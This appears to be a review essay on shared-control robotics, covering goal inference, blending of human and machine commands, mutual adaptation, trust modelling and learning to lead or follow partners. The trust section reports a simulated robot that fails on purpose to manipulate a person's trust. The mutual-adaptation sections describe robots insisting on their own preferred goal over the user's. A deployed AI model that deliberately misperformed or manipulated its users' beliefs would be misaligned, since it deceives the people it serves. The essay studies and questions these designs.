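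They trained the detector on 175,000 simulated trajectories, in which a language model chose plausible new targets. In further simulations, the detector caught 96.9% of switches within half a second when the robot was driving and 99.1% when it was moving its arm. It raised about 1.6 false alarms a minute for driving and 0.15 for the arm. False alarms matter because a system that abandons a goal too quickly may keep switching its help between targets.

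The benefit was smaller in recordings of real operators. Across 100 trials with a simulated robot, GUIDER 2.0 settled on the correct target earlier than its predecessor, by an average of 0.54 seconds for driving and about 0.2 seconds for the arm. The gain was about 0.7 seconds when operators redirected the arm between two cubes, but 0.04 seconds and not significant when they had to redirect the robot's base to a different area. In 20 recordings from a real robot, the average gain was 1.73 seconds but the median was 0.14, so a few recordings account for most of the improvement.

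Contreras and colleagues used recordings, so they could not test whether earlier predictions help an operator. Live assistance might also affect the robot's motion, which the detector uses as evidence. This could recreate the loop that Javdani and colleagues avoided.

In driving, the reason for an action can matter more than its target. A driver who swerves left may be avoiding an open car door or may be distracted. *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that arbitrates between the driver and the car in language instead of averaging their paths. It turns the driver's actions and the car's plan into short descriptions, such as "moderate" braking or a left turn. A vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, uses these descriptions and three recent camera images to infer why the driver acted. It then chooses the driver's plan, the car's plan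 or a combination. The system can also ask the driver for help when the car's planner seems uncertain.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the system in 40 simulated situations with a mock driver whose plans were correct 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. It accepted all the correct plans. With the least reliable driver, it made the right choice 90% of the time, but one in five of the plans it accepted was wrong. A set of fixed rules was right only about 60% of the time, partly because it never allowed the car to cross a solid line. In a separate benchmark of 180 driving scenarios, adding the system and human input to an autonomous driving model reduced the collision rate from 46.1% to 38.9%.

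The researchers also collected 38 survey responses about the 40 situations, and participants agreed with the system's decisions in 92% of cases. But they were judging still images and text, which is very different from being in a car that overrules your steering. Of the three recent systems, only Genua and colleagues' controller has been tested under controlled conditions with people operating it live, and its task was also the simplest, with six known, stationary items. GUIDER 2.0 can handle a changing set of possible destinations, and SAFe-Copilot can represent intentions other than destinations, such as giving way to a fire engine.

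### Copilots that do not infer a goal

A machine can also improve a person's movements without working out where they are going. *To the Noise and Back*, a 2023 method cited in *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), does this with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples of a skilled operator's actions. The machine adds some noise to the person's command and then uses the model to remove it, which tends to bring the command closer to what a skilled operator would do. The more noise it adds, the less the result depends on the person.

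This requires a good model of skilled actions. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, point out that building such a model may be harder than helping the person, and that a robot which can already do the task may not need an operator. Their residual copilot learns only a correction:

final command = person's command + scale × correction.

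The copilot receives the person's command and the positions of the robot and objects, and treats the command as an expression of what the person wants. It learns by trial and error in simulation, where a stand-in for the person supplies the commands. Sha and colleagues made the stand-in from less than five minutes of recorded control. The stand-in finds recorded commands similar to the current one and replays a short stretch from one of them, occasionally adding small disturbances.

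Researchers tested the copilot on assembly tasks with gaps of less than a millimetre. Twelve novices fitted gears onto shafts and pegs into holes, while four experienced operators threaded a large nut onto a bolt. The copilot improved success in all three tasks compared with unassisted control, by up to 30% for the nut. People generally finished faster and reported a lower workload. In the peg task, the copilot steadied the gripper above the peg while the person decided when to grasp it.

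Sha and colleagues also compared copilots with five kinds of simulated operator. On the nut task, progress never exceeded 34% with a diffusion copilot trained on expert actions, although the simulated expert reached 61% without a copilot. The residual copilot raised progress from 16% to 81% when paired with the model of human operators it had trained with, but only from 3% to 21% with a different model of the same people. On the peg task, it lowered the simulated expert's progress from 99% to 93%, which suggests that its corrections can hinder someone who doesn't need them.

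Zhou and colleagues returned to the original blending formula but used a pretrained vision-language-action model (VLA) for the machine's part. A VLA turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. When the person leaves the controller alone, β is 1 and the VLA has full control. The researchers tried three rules for when the person moves the robot:

- Takeover sets β to 0, so the person has full control.
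- Equal blending sets β to 0.5.
- Agreement-based blending sets β to 1 / (1 + exp(−6 cos φ)), where φ is the angle between the two commands. The VLA's share is 0.998 if they point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 0.002 if they are opposite.

Fourteen people tried each method on two simulated tasks, and 13 of them also used a real robot to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. The workload scores below run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

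| Control method | Success, simulation | Success, real robot | Workload, simulation | Workload, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | – | – |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 53.1 | 38.5 |
| Agreement-based blending | 75.0% | 67.2% | 31.1 | 41.2 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 32.2 | 36.2 |

With all three shared methods, people actively controlled the robot less than half the time on average. Each method had a significantly higher success rate than the person alone on the real robot, but only agreement-based blending did in simulation.

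Equal blending probably failed to help in simulation because one task required a long movement opposite to the VLA's. With a fixed half share of control, the VLA could keep cancelling the person's commands. A machine can therefore work against its user even without inferring their goal. Takeover and agreement-based blending reduce this problem by letting the person's command prevail when the two directly conflict. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that either kind of blending can still steer the robot into an obstacle when the person and the VLA choose different ways around it.

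The VLA was also very unreliable in these tasks, which left a person a lot of room to improve on it. In a different set of simulated tasks, the VLA completed 91.3% of the steps without help. Agreement-based blending with an expert operator raised this to 94.9%, with human input only 13.7% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the methods at home with a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia who had a lot of experience controlling robots. On the real robot, he was 15.5% faster with shared control than with direct control, and his success rate was the same. Yet he reported a higher workload with all three shared methods and ranked direct control first. He was only one user, and his preference might change with practice because he had no training with the shared methods. But in an earlier study of 17 people, including four with spinal cord injuries, some also preferred to keep more control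 than was best for their performance. For these users, the right value of β may be lower than the one at which they complete the most tasks.

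## What changes when the person adapts to the machine as well?

Methods such as hindsight optimisation assume that the person has one goal and that the machine's help will not change it. But a person who wants the bottle on the left may accept the one on the right after seeing the robot arm move towards it. If the machine can predict this, it has a reason to keep moving right for a while instead of complying at once. This process, in which each partner changes strategy in response to the other, is called mutual adaptation.

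### A model of how people give way

Nikolaidis and colleagues based their bottle experiment on the bounded-memory adaptation model, which draws on Herbert Simon's idea that people often lack the time and mental capacity to make perfectly rational decisions. In the model, a person considers only the robot's last few moves when working out which goal it is pursuing. If that goal differs from their own, they switch to it with probability α, their adaptability, which ranges from 0 for someone who never switches to 1 for someone who switches immediately.

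The person may also be unsure what the robot is doing. A robot moving straight ahead could be heading for either bottle, so the model halves the chance that the person switches. Someone with an α of 0.5 who wants the left bottle then has a 25% chance of switching to the one on the right.

The robot can observe neither the person's goal nor α, so the MOMDP tracks every combination of the two. After the robot takes action *a* and the person gives joystick input *u*, the new belief is

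b′(α, g′) ∝ P(u | g′) Σ_g P(g′ | g, α, a) b(α, g).

Here b(α, g) is the previous belief that the person has adaptability α and goal g, P(g′ | g, α, a) is the switching rule, and P(u | g′) is the probability of the input u if the person now wants g′.

Suppose the robot is certain that the person wants the left bottle, has no idea how adaptable they are, and moves clearly to the right. If every push reveals the person's goal, the next one changes the robot's belief about α as follows:

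| α | Before the push | After a push left | After a push right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 40% |

Real joystick users overshoot and make mistakes. If one push in ten goes the wrong way, a push to the left still leaves a 10% chance that the person has switched to the bottle on the right. The robot therefore has to infer the goal and α together.

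### When does it pay to insist?

The robot earns 11 points for the better bottle and 10 for the other, so it would always take the better one if there were no penalty for disagreement. At each step before the arm reaches a bottle, the robot loses 0.32 points if it is clearly pursuing a different goal from the person's, and less if its movement is ambiguous.

Insisting on the better bottle gains one point, but each step of disagreement loses 0.32 points, so insisting is worthwhile only if the robot expects fewer than about 3.1 steps of disagreement. On a long path, someone who switches with probability α after each step will disagree for 1/α steps on average. The expected penalty is then 0.32/α, which is less than one point if α is above 0.32.

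| α | Average steps of disagreement | Expected penalty | Net gain from insisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.28 | −0.28 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.64 | +0.36 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.43 | +0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.32 | +0.68 |

This simplification ignores discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, and assumes that the robot already knows α and so has nothing to learn. It also applies only to long paths. If the arm is three steps from the better bottle, insisting loses at most 0.96 points, so it is worthwhile even if the person will never give way. Similarly, in Nikolaidis and colleagues' simulations, completely stubborn users sometimes ended up with the better bottle because they had begun by moving straight ahead, and the arm was already close to it by the time the robot recognised that they were stubborn.

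Learning about α makes a brief attempt more attractive. If the five values in the first table are equally likely, one step of insisting has a 50% chance of changing the person's goal, for an average gain of half a point against a loss of 0.32. If the person refuses, the average value of α falls to 0.25, so on a long path another attempt would lose more than it is likely to gain. The robot should therefore try once and then comply, provided that the attempt hasn't made the other bottle harder to reach. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes a cautious way to do this. The robot first moves straight ahead, which keeps both bottles within reach, and watches whether the person keeps pushing left.

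The result depends heavily on numbers the designers chose. Doubling the penalty from 0.32 to 0.64 would raise the threshold for α to 0.64, so the robot would give way to many more people. Nikolaidis and colleagues did not derive the original 0.32 from how much a moment of disagreement bothers people.

### Do people follow the robot?

In the 2017 experiment, 51 people each used one of three versions of the robot. After two practice sessions, they chose which of two bottles they wanted the arm to pick up first, and the researchers made the other bottle the better choice. Each person then did the task three times. One version of the robot always went to the better bottle. Another gave one-way assistance, inferring the person's goal and helping with it. The third used the mutual-adaptation model.

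With mutual adaptation, 9 of 16 people guided the arm to the robot's preferred bottle in the last round, and 12 of 16 did so at least once. Only one of those who changed gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour. With one-way assistance, 15 of 17 people went to their original choice every time. This is good evidence that the robot's movements caused most of the changes. Average rewards were significantly higher with mutual adaptation than with one-way assistance. They were highest with the robot that always took the better bottle, as the design guaranteed.

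Participants rated their trust in the mutually adaptive robot at 3.94 out of 5 on average, significantly higher than for the robot that ignored them (p = 0.010). They also rated it a better collaborator. One-way assistance received the highest trust ratings. The difference from mutual adaptation was not significant, but with only 16 and 17 people in the groups, the test could easily have missed a real difference of half a point.

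The experiment also leaves unclear what people were adapting to. One bottle was better only because the experimenters had assigned it a higher reward. Participants couldn't see a reason to prefer it, such as a weak grip on the other bottle, so the experiment shows that many people will follow a robot without knowing why. They might have followed it just as readily if it had been wrong. The extra point comes from the researchers' scoring and doesn't measure any practical benefit.

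The instructions may have made people more compliant. The researchers told participants in the mutual-adaptation and one-way groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. Since both groups heard this, it cannot easily explain why one switched more than the other. But the group whose robot always ignored them was not told this, which may partly explain why they trusted their robot less.

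In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues had earlier tested the model online with 69 people and a simulated robot. Each person helped the robot carry a table out of a room. It was better to turn the table so that the robot faced the door, because its sensors could then detect the exit. The table started at a slight angle that made turning it the other way look quicker, and the researchers kept only participants who preferred that direction. If the two partners turned in opposite directions, the table did not move.

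With the mutually adaptive robot, 57% of people ended up turning the table the robot's way, compared with 26% after cross-training. In cross-training, the person and robot swap roles so that the robot can learn the person's preference. A third robot never gave way, so everybody had to adapt to finish the task. People found this robot less trustworthy than the mutually adaptive one (p = 0.048), although their satisfaction did not differ significantly.

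The table study has better evidence on whether guiding people reduces trust, because it tested directly whether the mutually adaptive robot's ratings were more than half a point lower than those for cross-training. It ruled this out for trustworthiness and four other ratings. But half a point is a sizeable margin on a five-point scale, and the participants had spent only a short time clicking buttons.

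Some participants who gave way invented explanations for the robot's behavior, such as that "maybe the robot could not move backwards". The model doesn't distinguish them from people who give way because they are tired of arguing, or from people who have learned that the robot's way is better. In their 2017 overview, Nikolaidis and colleagues describe a separate model for this last group, in which people see the results of the robot's actions and may revise their view of what works. The difference matters when the robot is absent, because only someone who has learned the better method has a reason to keep using it.

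The table study also showed how a robot can make wrong inferences when both partners change direction. A pilot with 30 people used a model in which a person remembered only the previous step. In 23% of cases, the person and robot kept switching at the same time, like two pedestrians trying to pass each other. When the person returned to their original direction, the robot had just been turning that way too, so it wrongly inferred that they were following its lead and did not give way when they insisted on that direction. With a three-step memory in the model, the robot could recognise that the person was going back to an earlier choice.

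### Planning with a model of trust

A person's willingness to let a robot act may depend on what they have seen it do. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) models trust as the hidden state in a POMDP. In the paper's task, a robot clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person can either take over or let it continue.

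| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

The model gives the probability that the person leaves the robot alone as 1 / (1 + exp(−V)). V is the expected reward if the robot tries, based on how likely the person thinks it is to succeed. If they think the robot has an 80% chance of succeeding with the wine glass, V is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 9 = 0.6, and they leave the robot alone 65% of the time. If they think the chance is 60%, V is −1.8 and they leave it alone 14% of the time. With a bottle, a 60% chance of success is enough for a V of 0.6.

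Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people who rated their trust after each action. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell further when it had been high. The version of the model that included trust fit the data only slightly better, and it had more adjustable parameters.

The resulting policy moves the bottles first and the wine glass last, so that the person sees several successes before the riskiest action. The comparison robot ignored trust and began with the glass. Both robots always succeeded. With the trust-based policy, people took over the glass 31% less often in an online study of 201 people and 71% less often in a study of 20 people with a real robot. Team rewards were significantly higher in both studies.

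Starting with easy objects therefore worked, but the experiments are weaker evidence for the model, because a designer could have programmed that order by hand. People's average trust ratings also did not differ significantly between the two policies. Chen and colleagues suggest a possible reason, that early successes raise trust more than later ones. A robot that starts with the glass will sometimes succeed with it at the beginning.

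A model of trust is more useful when people may trust the robot too much. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that drops the wine glass 90% of the time and can also fail deliberately. It first reaches for the fish can to test whether the person takes over. If they don't, it infers that their trust is high and fails with the bottles on purpose, so that they will step in when it reaches for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy scored better than one that tried to maximise trust, averaging −1.36 points compared with −1.65.

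No participant experienced a deliberate failure, so these results don't show how people would react if they found out that a failure was deliberate. The robot arm could not speak, but one that could might simply warn the person that it often drops glasses. Even if deliberate failure improved the team's score, whether it is justified to guide people this way would still be an open question. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020), a later project that took a broader approach to trust, reports that correcting the partners' beliefs about each other's intentions and abilities improved both team performance and trust.

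### Adapting to the help itself

People can change how they steer when a machine helps them, even if their goal stays the same. Many shared-autonomy systems infer the goal by assuming that the user gives the same commands with help as without it. Aronson and Short tested this assumption in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (2024), using a computer game in which 24 people steered a fast-moving spiked ball into drifting bubbles. Each person played without help, with control split equally between person and machine, and with the machine in full control. In the last case, key presses affected only the machine's estimate of which bubble the person wanted.

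People popped more bubbles as the machine's share of control rose, but they also changed their strategy. Ten described steering in a general direction when control was equally shared, compared with three when they had no help. One said they "stopped caring about accuracy" because the system took care of it. When the machine had full control, ten said they pressed keys more or less at random and eight said they gave very little input. The recorded key presses also changed direction least often when the machine had full control.

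These changes can lead the machine to infer the wrong goal. A person who presses any key because the machine does the rest is not choosing a particular bubble, but the machine still treats the key press as evidence of a choice. The changes also complicate the usual explanation of why assistance improves performance, since some of the improvement may come from people learning how to use the assistance.

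In a second study, Aronson and Short asked passers-by to steer a robot arm to one of two cups of sweets. The "assistance" had no information about the cups and pulled the arm towards three other points. Thirty people each made eight attempts. In the first four, the machine had half of the control, and people succeeded 35% of the time. The researchers then adjusted the difficulty to suit each person. Five people who had done well were given a faster arm, with the machine's share of control raised to 80%, and still succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts. All 30 people succeeded at least once.

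Some of this may be ordinary correction, in which a person sees the arm drift and pushes it back. But several participants described deliberately looking for positions where the arm would stay still, or moving it around first to learn how it responded. Participants also improved slightly with practice at the same difficulty, averaging 0.3 more successful attempts in the late half of each set than in the early half. The study had no unassisted condition for comparison, and some people had watched others play first.

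Exploratory movements are a particular problem for a robot estimating α. If someone pushes right only to see how the arm responds, the robot may conclude that they have accepted the bottle on the right. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) therefore analyses assistance as part of the system that the user is controlling. This makes it possible to study how the assistance responds to different inputs without assuming how people will behave.

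People can learn to use a machine quickly. *One Body, Two Minds* (2026) describes tests of a robotic hand that a person and an autonomous program operate together. Average completion time fell from 306 seconds in the first trial to 251 in the second and 235 in the third, with no significant change between the last two. The paper attributes the improvement mainly to people adapting, although some of it may come from practice at the task.

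### When willingness to adapt changes

In the 2017 model, a person's α stays the same throughout the task. Somebody who goes along with a robot at first may lose patience, however. Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025), in *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, model this for a person and robot carrying an object through gaps between obstacles. The robot estimates which route the person would prefer, allowing for differences in how people judge distance and risk. It then calculates the person's stubbornness as

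φ = φ₀ exp(D / η),

where φ₀ is their stubbornness at the start, D is the accumulated disagreement and η is their tolerance. At every step, D grows by the estimated probability that the person would rather be going another way. The robot leads until φ exceeds 1, then follows the person for the rest of the task.

With φ₀ at 0.5 and η at 5, the robot hands over the lead after five steps if there is a 70% chance that the person prefers another route, and after 18 steps if the chance is 20%. But the formula uses only the person's predicted preferences, not how hard they are pulling, so the robot might give way to someone who was happy to follow. Twenty people provided feedback for the study, but the evidence that the method improves teamwork comes from simulations.

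*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) describes a robot that estimates during the task how many levels ahead the person is reasoning, then computes its best response. Contreras and colleagues' GUIDER 2.0 can detect that an operator has switched targets, but it does not model whether the robot's behaviour prompted the switch.

Over repeated encounters, people also learn how adaptable the robot is. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian et al., 2026) notes that drivers may refuse to let a self-driving car merge once they have learned that it always hesitates. A model with only α might classify these drivers as stubborn, when they are responding to the car's past behaviour. BAIT instead uses two hidden variables. One is the driver's current strategy, such as how much weight they give to making progress and to avoiding a collision,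 which can change within seconds. The other is their belief about whether the robot is assertive or defensive, which changes slowly over many encounters and affects which strategy they choose.

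## Can a machine learn when to lead and when to follow?

A self-driving car that always gives way leaves every decision to the other drivers. Agents that train with a varied population of fixed partners similarly learn to infer what their partner is doing and adapt to it. This is the right approach if the partner can't change. But it gives a partner who could switch to a better plan no reason to do so, and two such agents may each wait for the other to begin. To do better, a machine has to find out whether its partner will follow and what that partner can do.

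### Leading a partner whose rule is known

In the simplest case, the machine knows exactly how its partner adapts. *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team* (Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein, 2009) analysed this case using a repeated two-player game. In each round, the machine picks a row of a table while its partner picks a column, and the team earns the number in the cell where they meet.

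| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The partner assumes that the machine will repeat its last move, and picks the column that would earn the most if it did. So far the two have played row 1 and column 1, for 25 points a round. They would earn 40 in the opposite corner, but the partner won't leave column 1 until the machine has left row 1.

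If the machine goes straight to row 3, the team earns nothing in that round because the partner is still in column 1. The partner then moves to column 3, and the team earns 40 in every later round. If the machine plays row 2 first instead, the team earns 10 and the partner moves to column 2. The machine can then move to row 3, which earns the team 33 in that round and 40 in every later round.

| Total after | Staying in row 1 | Jumping to row 3 | Going through row 2 |
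|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 25 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 rounds | 50 | 40 | 43 |
| 3 rounds | 75 | 80 | 83 |
| 4 rounds | 100 | 120 | 123 |

Both routes overtake staying put in the third round, and the gradual route remains three points ahead of the jump. If the game ended after two rounds, the machine would have done better by staying put.

The best route depends on the partner's memory. Suppose the partner looks at the machine's last three moves and expects each to recur as often as it appeared there. To jump, the machine has to play row 3 twice, earning 0 points each time, before the partner moves to column 3. The gradual route takes two rounds at 10 points and three at 33. Compared with earning 40 every round, the jump now loses 80 points and the gradual route 81, so the jump is slightly better. (Stone and colleagues draw the same conclusion but print a larger difference, because they enter 25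 instead of 15 for the loss in the starting round.) With this partner, neither route earns more in total than staying with the starting move until the sixth round.

A partner who sometimes acts at random can also change which outcome the machine should aim for. In one of the paper's examples, the machine should lead the partner to an outcome worth 100 if the partner acts at random 30% of the time. At 40%, it should aim for an outcome worth 99, because the partner's random actions will often lead to one of the other payoffs in the same row, and these are higher than the other payoffs in the row containing 100.

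Gradual routes matter more in larger games. Stone and colleagues generated 1,000 random games of each size, with a partner who remembers one move. Only 44 of the three-by-three games had any starting point from which the machine should not jump straight to the best row, compared with 928 of the ten-by-ten games. Finding the best route is quick with this partner, but the work grows exponentially with the length of the partner's memory. In 30 seconds, a laptop of the time could solve a 60-by-60 game if the partner remembered one move, but only a four-by-four game if it remembered five.

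Leading becomes harder with more than one follower. *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates* (Agmon and Stone, 2012) gives an example in which a machine has two teammates, each with two options. The machine can raise the team's payoff from 5 to 8 by changing its own move. The team would earn 20 if both teammates then switched, but only 4 or 6 if just one did. Each teammate expects the other not to switch, so neither does, and nothing the machine does can get the team to 20.

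The machine may also be wrong about who is leading. In another of Agmon and Stone's games, the best outcome is worth 22 points a round. Two leaders who recognise each other go straight to it and lose nothing. If the machine goes straight there and its partner turns out to be a follower, the team loses 22 points while the partner catches up. Leading a follower there gradually loses only 12, but the same route loses 17 if the partner has already gone to the best outcome. The partner could also be a leader who has mistaken the machine for a follower. If all three kinds of partner are equally likely, the machine does best by treating its partner as a follower, which loses 14 points on average, compared with about 15 and 19 for the other two assumptions.

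### No method works with every adaptive partner

These calculations assume that the machine knows its partner's rule, or has a short list of possible rules. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved that without this knowledge, no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every possible partner, even if each of those partners would cooperate with some fixed strategy. Their result concerns two players who repeat the same small game, where the partner's strategy may depend in any way on everything that has happened so far.

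They illustrate the problem with this game:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Machine plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Some partners respond to a single mismatch by playing safe forever, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. The machine can't predict the partner's opening move, so it can't be sure of avoiding a mismatch. After one, the team earns 1 point a round instead of 2, whatever the machine learns later.

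Learning can still fail when partners who never forgive are excluded. Loftin and Oliehoek consider "open-ended" partners, with whom the machine can always recover from its mistakes. Suppose a learning machine would play 1 for *n* rounds before trying 2. One possible partner plays safe for *n* + 1 rounds and then plays 1, but only if the machine hasn't switched. A machine that kept playing 1 would earn 2 points a round from then on. The learning machine switches one round too early, and the same can happen on its next attempt. More patience doesn't solve this, because another possible partner waits even longer. A machine that never switched would fail with partners who are waiting for it to play 2.

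The proof requires a partner whose patience lasts slightly longer than the machine's, and nothing suggests that people behave this way. The result shows that a designer has to assume something about how partners adapt, but not how often a learning machine would fail with real partners.

One such assumption is that the partner has a limited memory. A partner who remembers only the last few moves will eventually forget what the machine did earlier, so the machine can try one option long enough to see how the partner settles down, then try another. The partner in the 2009 game has this kind of memory. Loftin and Oliehoek consider the assumption too restrictive because people can remember much more than the last few moves. They suggest assuming instead that partners choose how to adapt based on what they expect the machine to do, but they did not prove that this would be enough.

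### Reasoning about a partner who reasons back

Levels of reasoning are one way to make that assumption precise. Imagine two cooks who can't talk to each other and can make any of three salads, each of which needs one ingredient from each side of the kitchen. A level-0 cook always makes the same salad. A level-1 cook expects a level-0 partner, so it waits to see which ingredient the partner picks up and then fetches the matching one. A level-2 cook expects a level-1 partner, who will wait, so it picks up an ingredient immediately.

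A level-2 cook therefore works well with a level-1 cook. Two level-1 cooks may stand still until time runs out, each waiting for evidence that only the other can provide, while two level-2 cooks may both start at once on different salads. Mu and colleagues' language-model agents also did best when their levels differed by one.

The interactive POMDP, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005, turns these levels into a planning problem. In an ordinary POMDP, the hidden state might include the salad that the partner wants to make. In an interactive POMDP, it includes a whole model of the partner, made up of what the partner believes and the policy that follows from those beliefs. As Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) explain in *NestRL*, the states that an agent at level *l* considers are

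ISₗ = S × Mₗ₋₁,

where S is the set of physical states and Mₗ₋₁ is the set of possible partner models one level down. The partner's beliefs can in turn cover models of the agent at the level below that, until level 0, where an agent considers only the physical world.

After taking action *a* and receiving observation *o*, the agent updates its belief with

b′(s′, m′) ∝ P(o | s′, m′, a) Σ P(s′, m′ | s, m, a) b(s, m).

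The sum runs over every combination of a physical state *s* and a partner model *m*. This is Bayes' rule again, but the agent's actions can now also change the partner's beliefs. If the robot picks up a tomato, a partner who sees it becomes more confident that the robot is making tomato salad. A robot that plans with this model can pick up the tomato partly for that reason.

Solving such a model exactly is impractical in all but tiny problems, because every possible partner has beliefs about every possible agent, and these beliefs all change at every step. Two research groups have instead built the levels into training. They create partners that adapt, then let a new agent learn by trial and error how to deal with them.

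### Partners who can follow some conventions but not others

A chef who joins a kitchen could fit in with the existing division of work, or could suggest a better one by starting to do things differently. Whether the second option works depends on the other cooks, since perhaps only some of them can use a particular tool. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, designed a training method for this situation. It has three stages:

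- Train 30 or 40 agents separately in self-play and test every pair. Agents that do well with the same partners go into one group, and each group represents a convention.
- Train followers who can adapt, but only within limits. Each follower practises with agents from two or more of the conventions, never from all of them.
- Train the final agent with a mixture of the fixed agents and the followers.

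The final agent doesn't know which kind of partner it has. It would miss the better conventions that some partners know if it always followed, and it would fail with every partner who can't play the best convention if it always insisted on that one. Training therefore favours an agent that tries a better convention for a while, watches the partner's response, and then continues or follows the partner's lead.

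Sriraman and colleagues tested this in three tasks. In the first, a matching game, two agents try to choose the same one of eight actions over 20 rounds. In the second, they have to meet at one of six landmarks. In the third, called Task-Relay, they pass an object back and forth and apply tools to it, following one of five manufacturing routes. The table compares the results with those of Fictitious Co-Play, using the versions of the tasks in which every convention has a different value. Each figure is the average percentage of the best score possible with that partner.

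| Task | Method | Fixed partners | Trained followers | Hand-written followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | Fictitious Co-Play | 95% | 39% | 49% |
| | ConventionPlay | 86% | 81% | 51% |
| Landmarks | Fictitious Co-Play | 87% | 75% | 63% |
| | ConventionPlay | 97% | 91% | 78% |
| Task-Relay | Fictitious Co-Play | 53% | 18% | 28% |
| | ConventionPlay | 63% | 67% | 68% |

Sriraman and colleagues summarise ConventionPlay's results on tasks where conventions differ in value as a gain of 10–50% with adaptive partners and a loss of 0–5% with fixed ones. The loss is larger in a few of their detailed results, reaching 7 points in one version of Task-Relay and 9 in the matching game when every partner counts equally, regardless of what its convention is worth. When all conventions were worth the same, there was nothing to gain by steering, and ConventionPlay generally did about as well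 as the best alternatives.

The hand-written followers are a harder test, because ConventionPlay had not trained with partners of that design. In the matching game, each follower repeats a default action and switches only if it sees the one other action it knows. ConventionPlay had almost no advantage with these followers in that game, probably because an agent has to try up to seven actions to find the right one.

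Probing wastes rounds when a partner can't change. When a partner in the matching game always played the least valuable action, ConventionPlay spent three to six of the 20 rounds trying other actions, while most other agents joined the partner within one to three rounds.

Suppose a partner's current convention earns the team 5 points a round, a better one would earn 8, and the machine spends four rounds trying to introduce the better one, during which the team earns nothing. Over 20 rounds, following the partner's convention earns 100 points. Trying to lead earns 128 if the partner switches and 80 if not, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of switching is above about 42%. Over 100 rounds, following earns 500 points, and trying to lead earns 768 if the partner switches and 480 if not, so the machine should try to lead even if the chance of switching is only 7%.

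ConventionPlay learns how long to persist from the mixture of partners it meets in training, rather than by calculating this chance explicitly. If real partners are more rigid than its training partners, it will probe too much, and if they are more flexible, it may give up too soon. The tests included no people, so they don't show which error is more likely with a human partner, or how annoying people would find the probing.

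In Task-Relay, ConventionPlay also avoided a deadlock in which each agent keeps making noncommittal moves while it waits for the other to choose a route. An earlier method trains a series of agents, each as a best response to those before it. In the version where all routes are worth the same, its agents earned 88% of the maximum with fixed partners but only 9% with trained followers. ConventionPlay earned 83% with both.

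### Training each level against the one below

NestRL, a method from Biswas and colleagues, uses a similar ladder, but the final agent trains only with followers. The researchers tested it in a version of Overcooked with three salads, where neither cook can reach all the ingredients for any salad. Each game lasts 40 time steps, and the same two cooks play five games in a row, so they can learn from one game to the next.

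The level-0 cooks follow hand-written rules, and each makes only one salad. The level-1 cooks train with them and learn to wait. In 85.5% of games where somebody got an ingredient onto the plate, the level-1 cook committed to a salad after its partner did. The level-2 agent trains with ten of these level-1 cooks and learns to lead. It committed first in 79.6% of such games with cooks it had not trained with, and when it led, the other cook's first ingredient belonged to the same salad 84% of the time.

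The level-2 agent succeeded in 82% of games with unseen level-1 cooks, while an agent with the same design that had trained only with level-0 cooks succeeded in 63%. Five older designs also did better when they trained with adaptive cooks, so the improvement doesn't depend on the level-2 agent's design. The older designs include PACE, which rewards an agent during training for working out which partner it has, Generalist, which only gives the agent a memory, and LIAMX, a version of LIAM that keeps its memory from one game to the next.

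| Agent design | Success after training with fixed cooks | Success after training with adaptive cooks |
|---|---|---|
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| NestRL | 63% | 82% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |

After the change, three of the older designs scored higher than NestRL's own, although PACE was only one point ahead. LIAMX went from last place to first. This is good evidence that the choice of training partners matters more than the details of the network, at least for partners of this kind. All the designs had done well with fixed cooks, but those results did not predict how badly they would do with adaptive ones. NestRL also helped in a different game, where two agents must stand next to the same fruit to collect it. It succeeded 86% of the time with unseen followers, compared with 58% for the best agent trained only with fixed partners.

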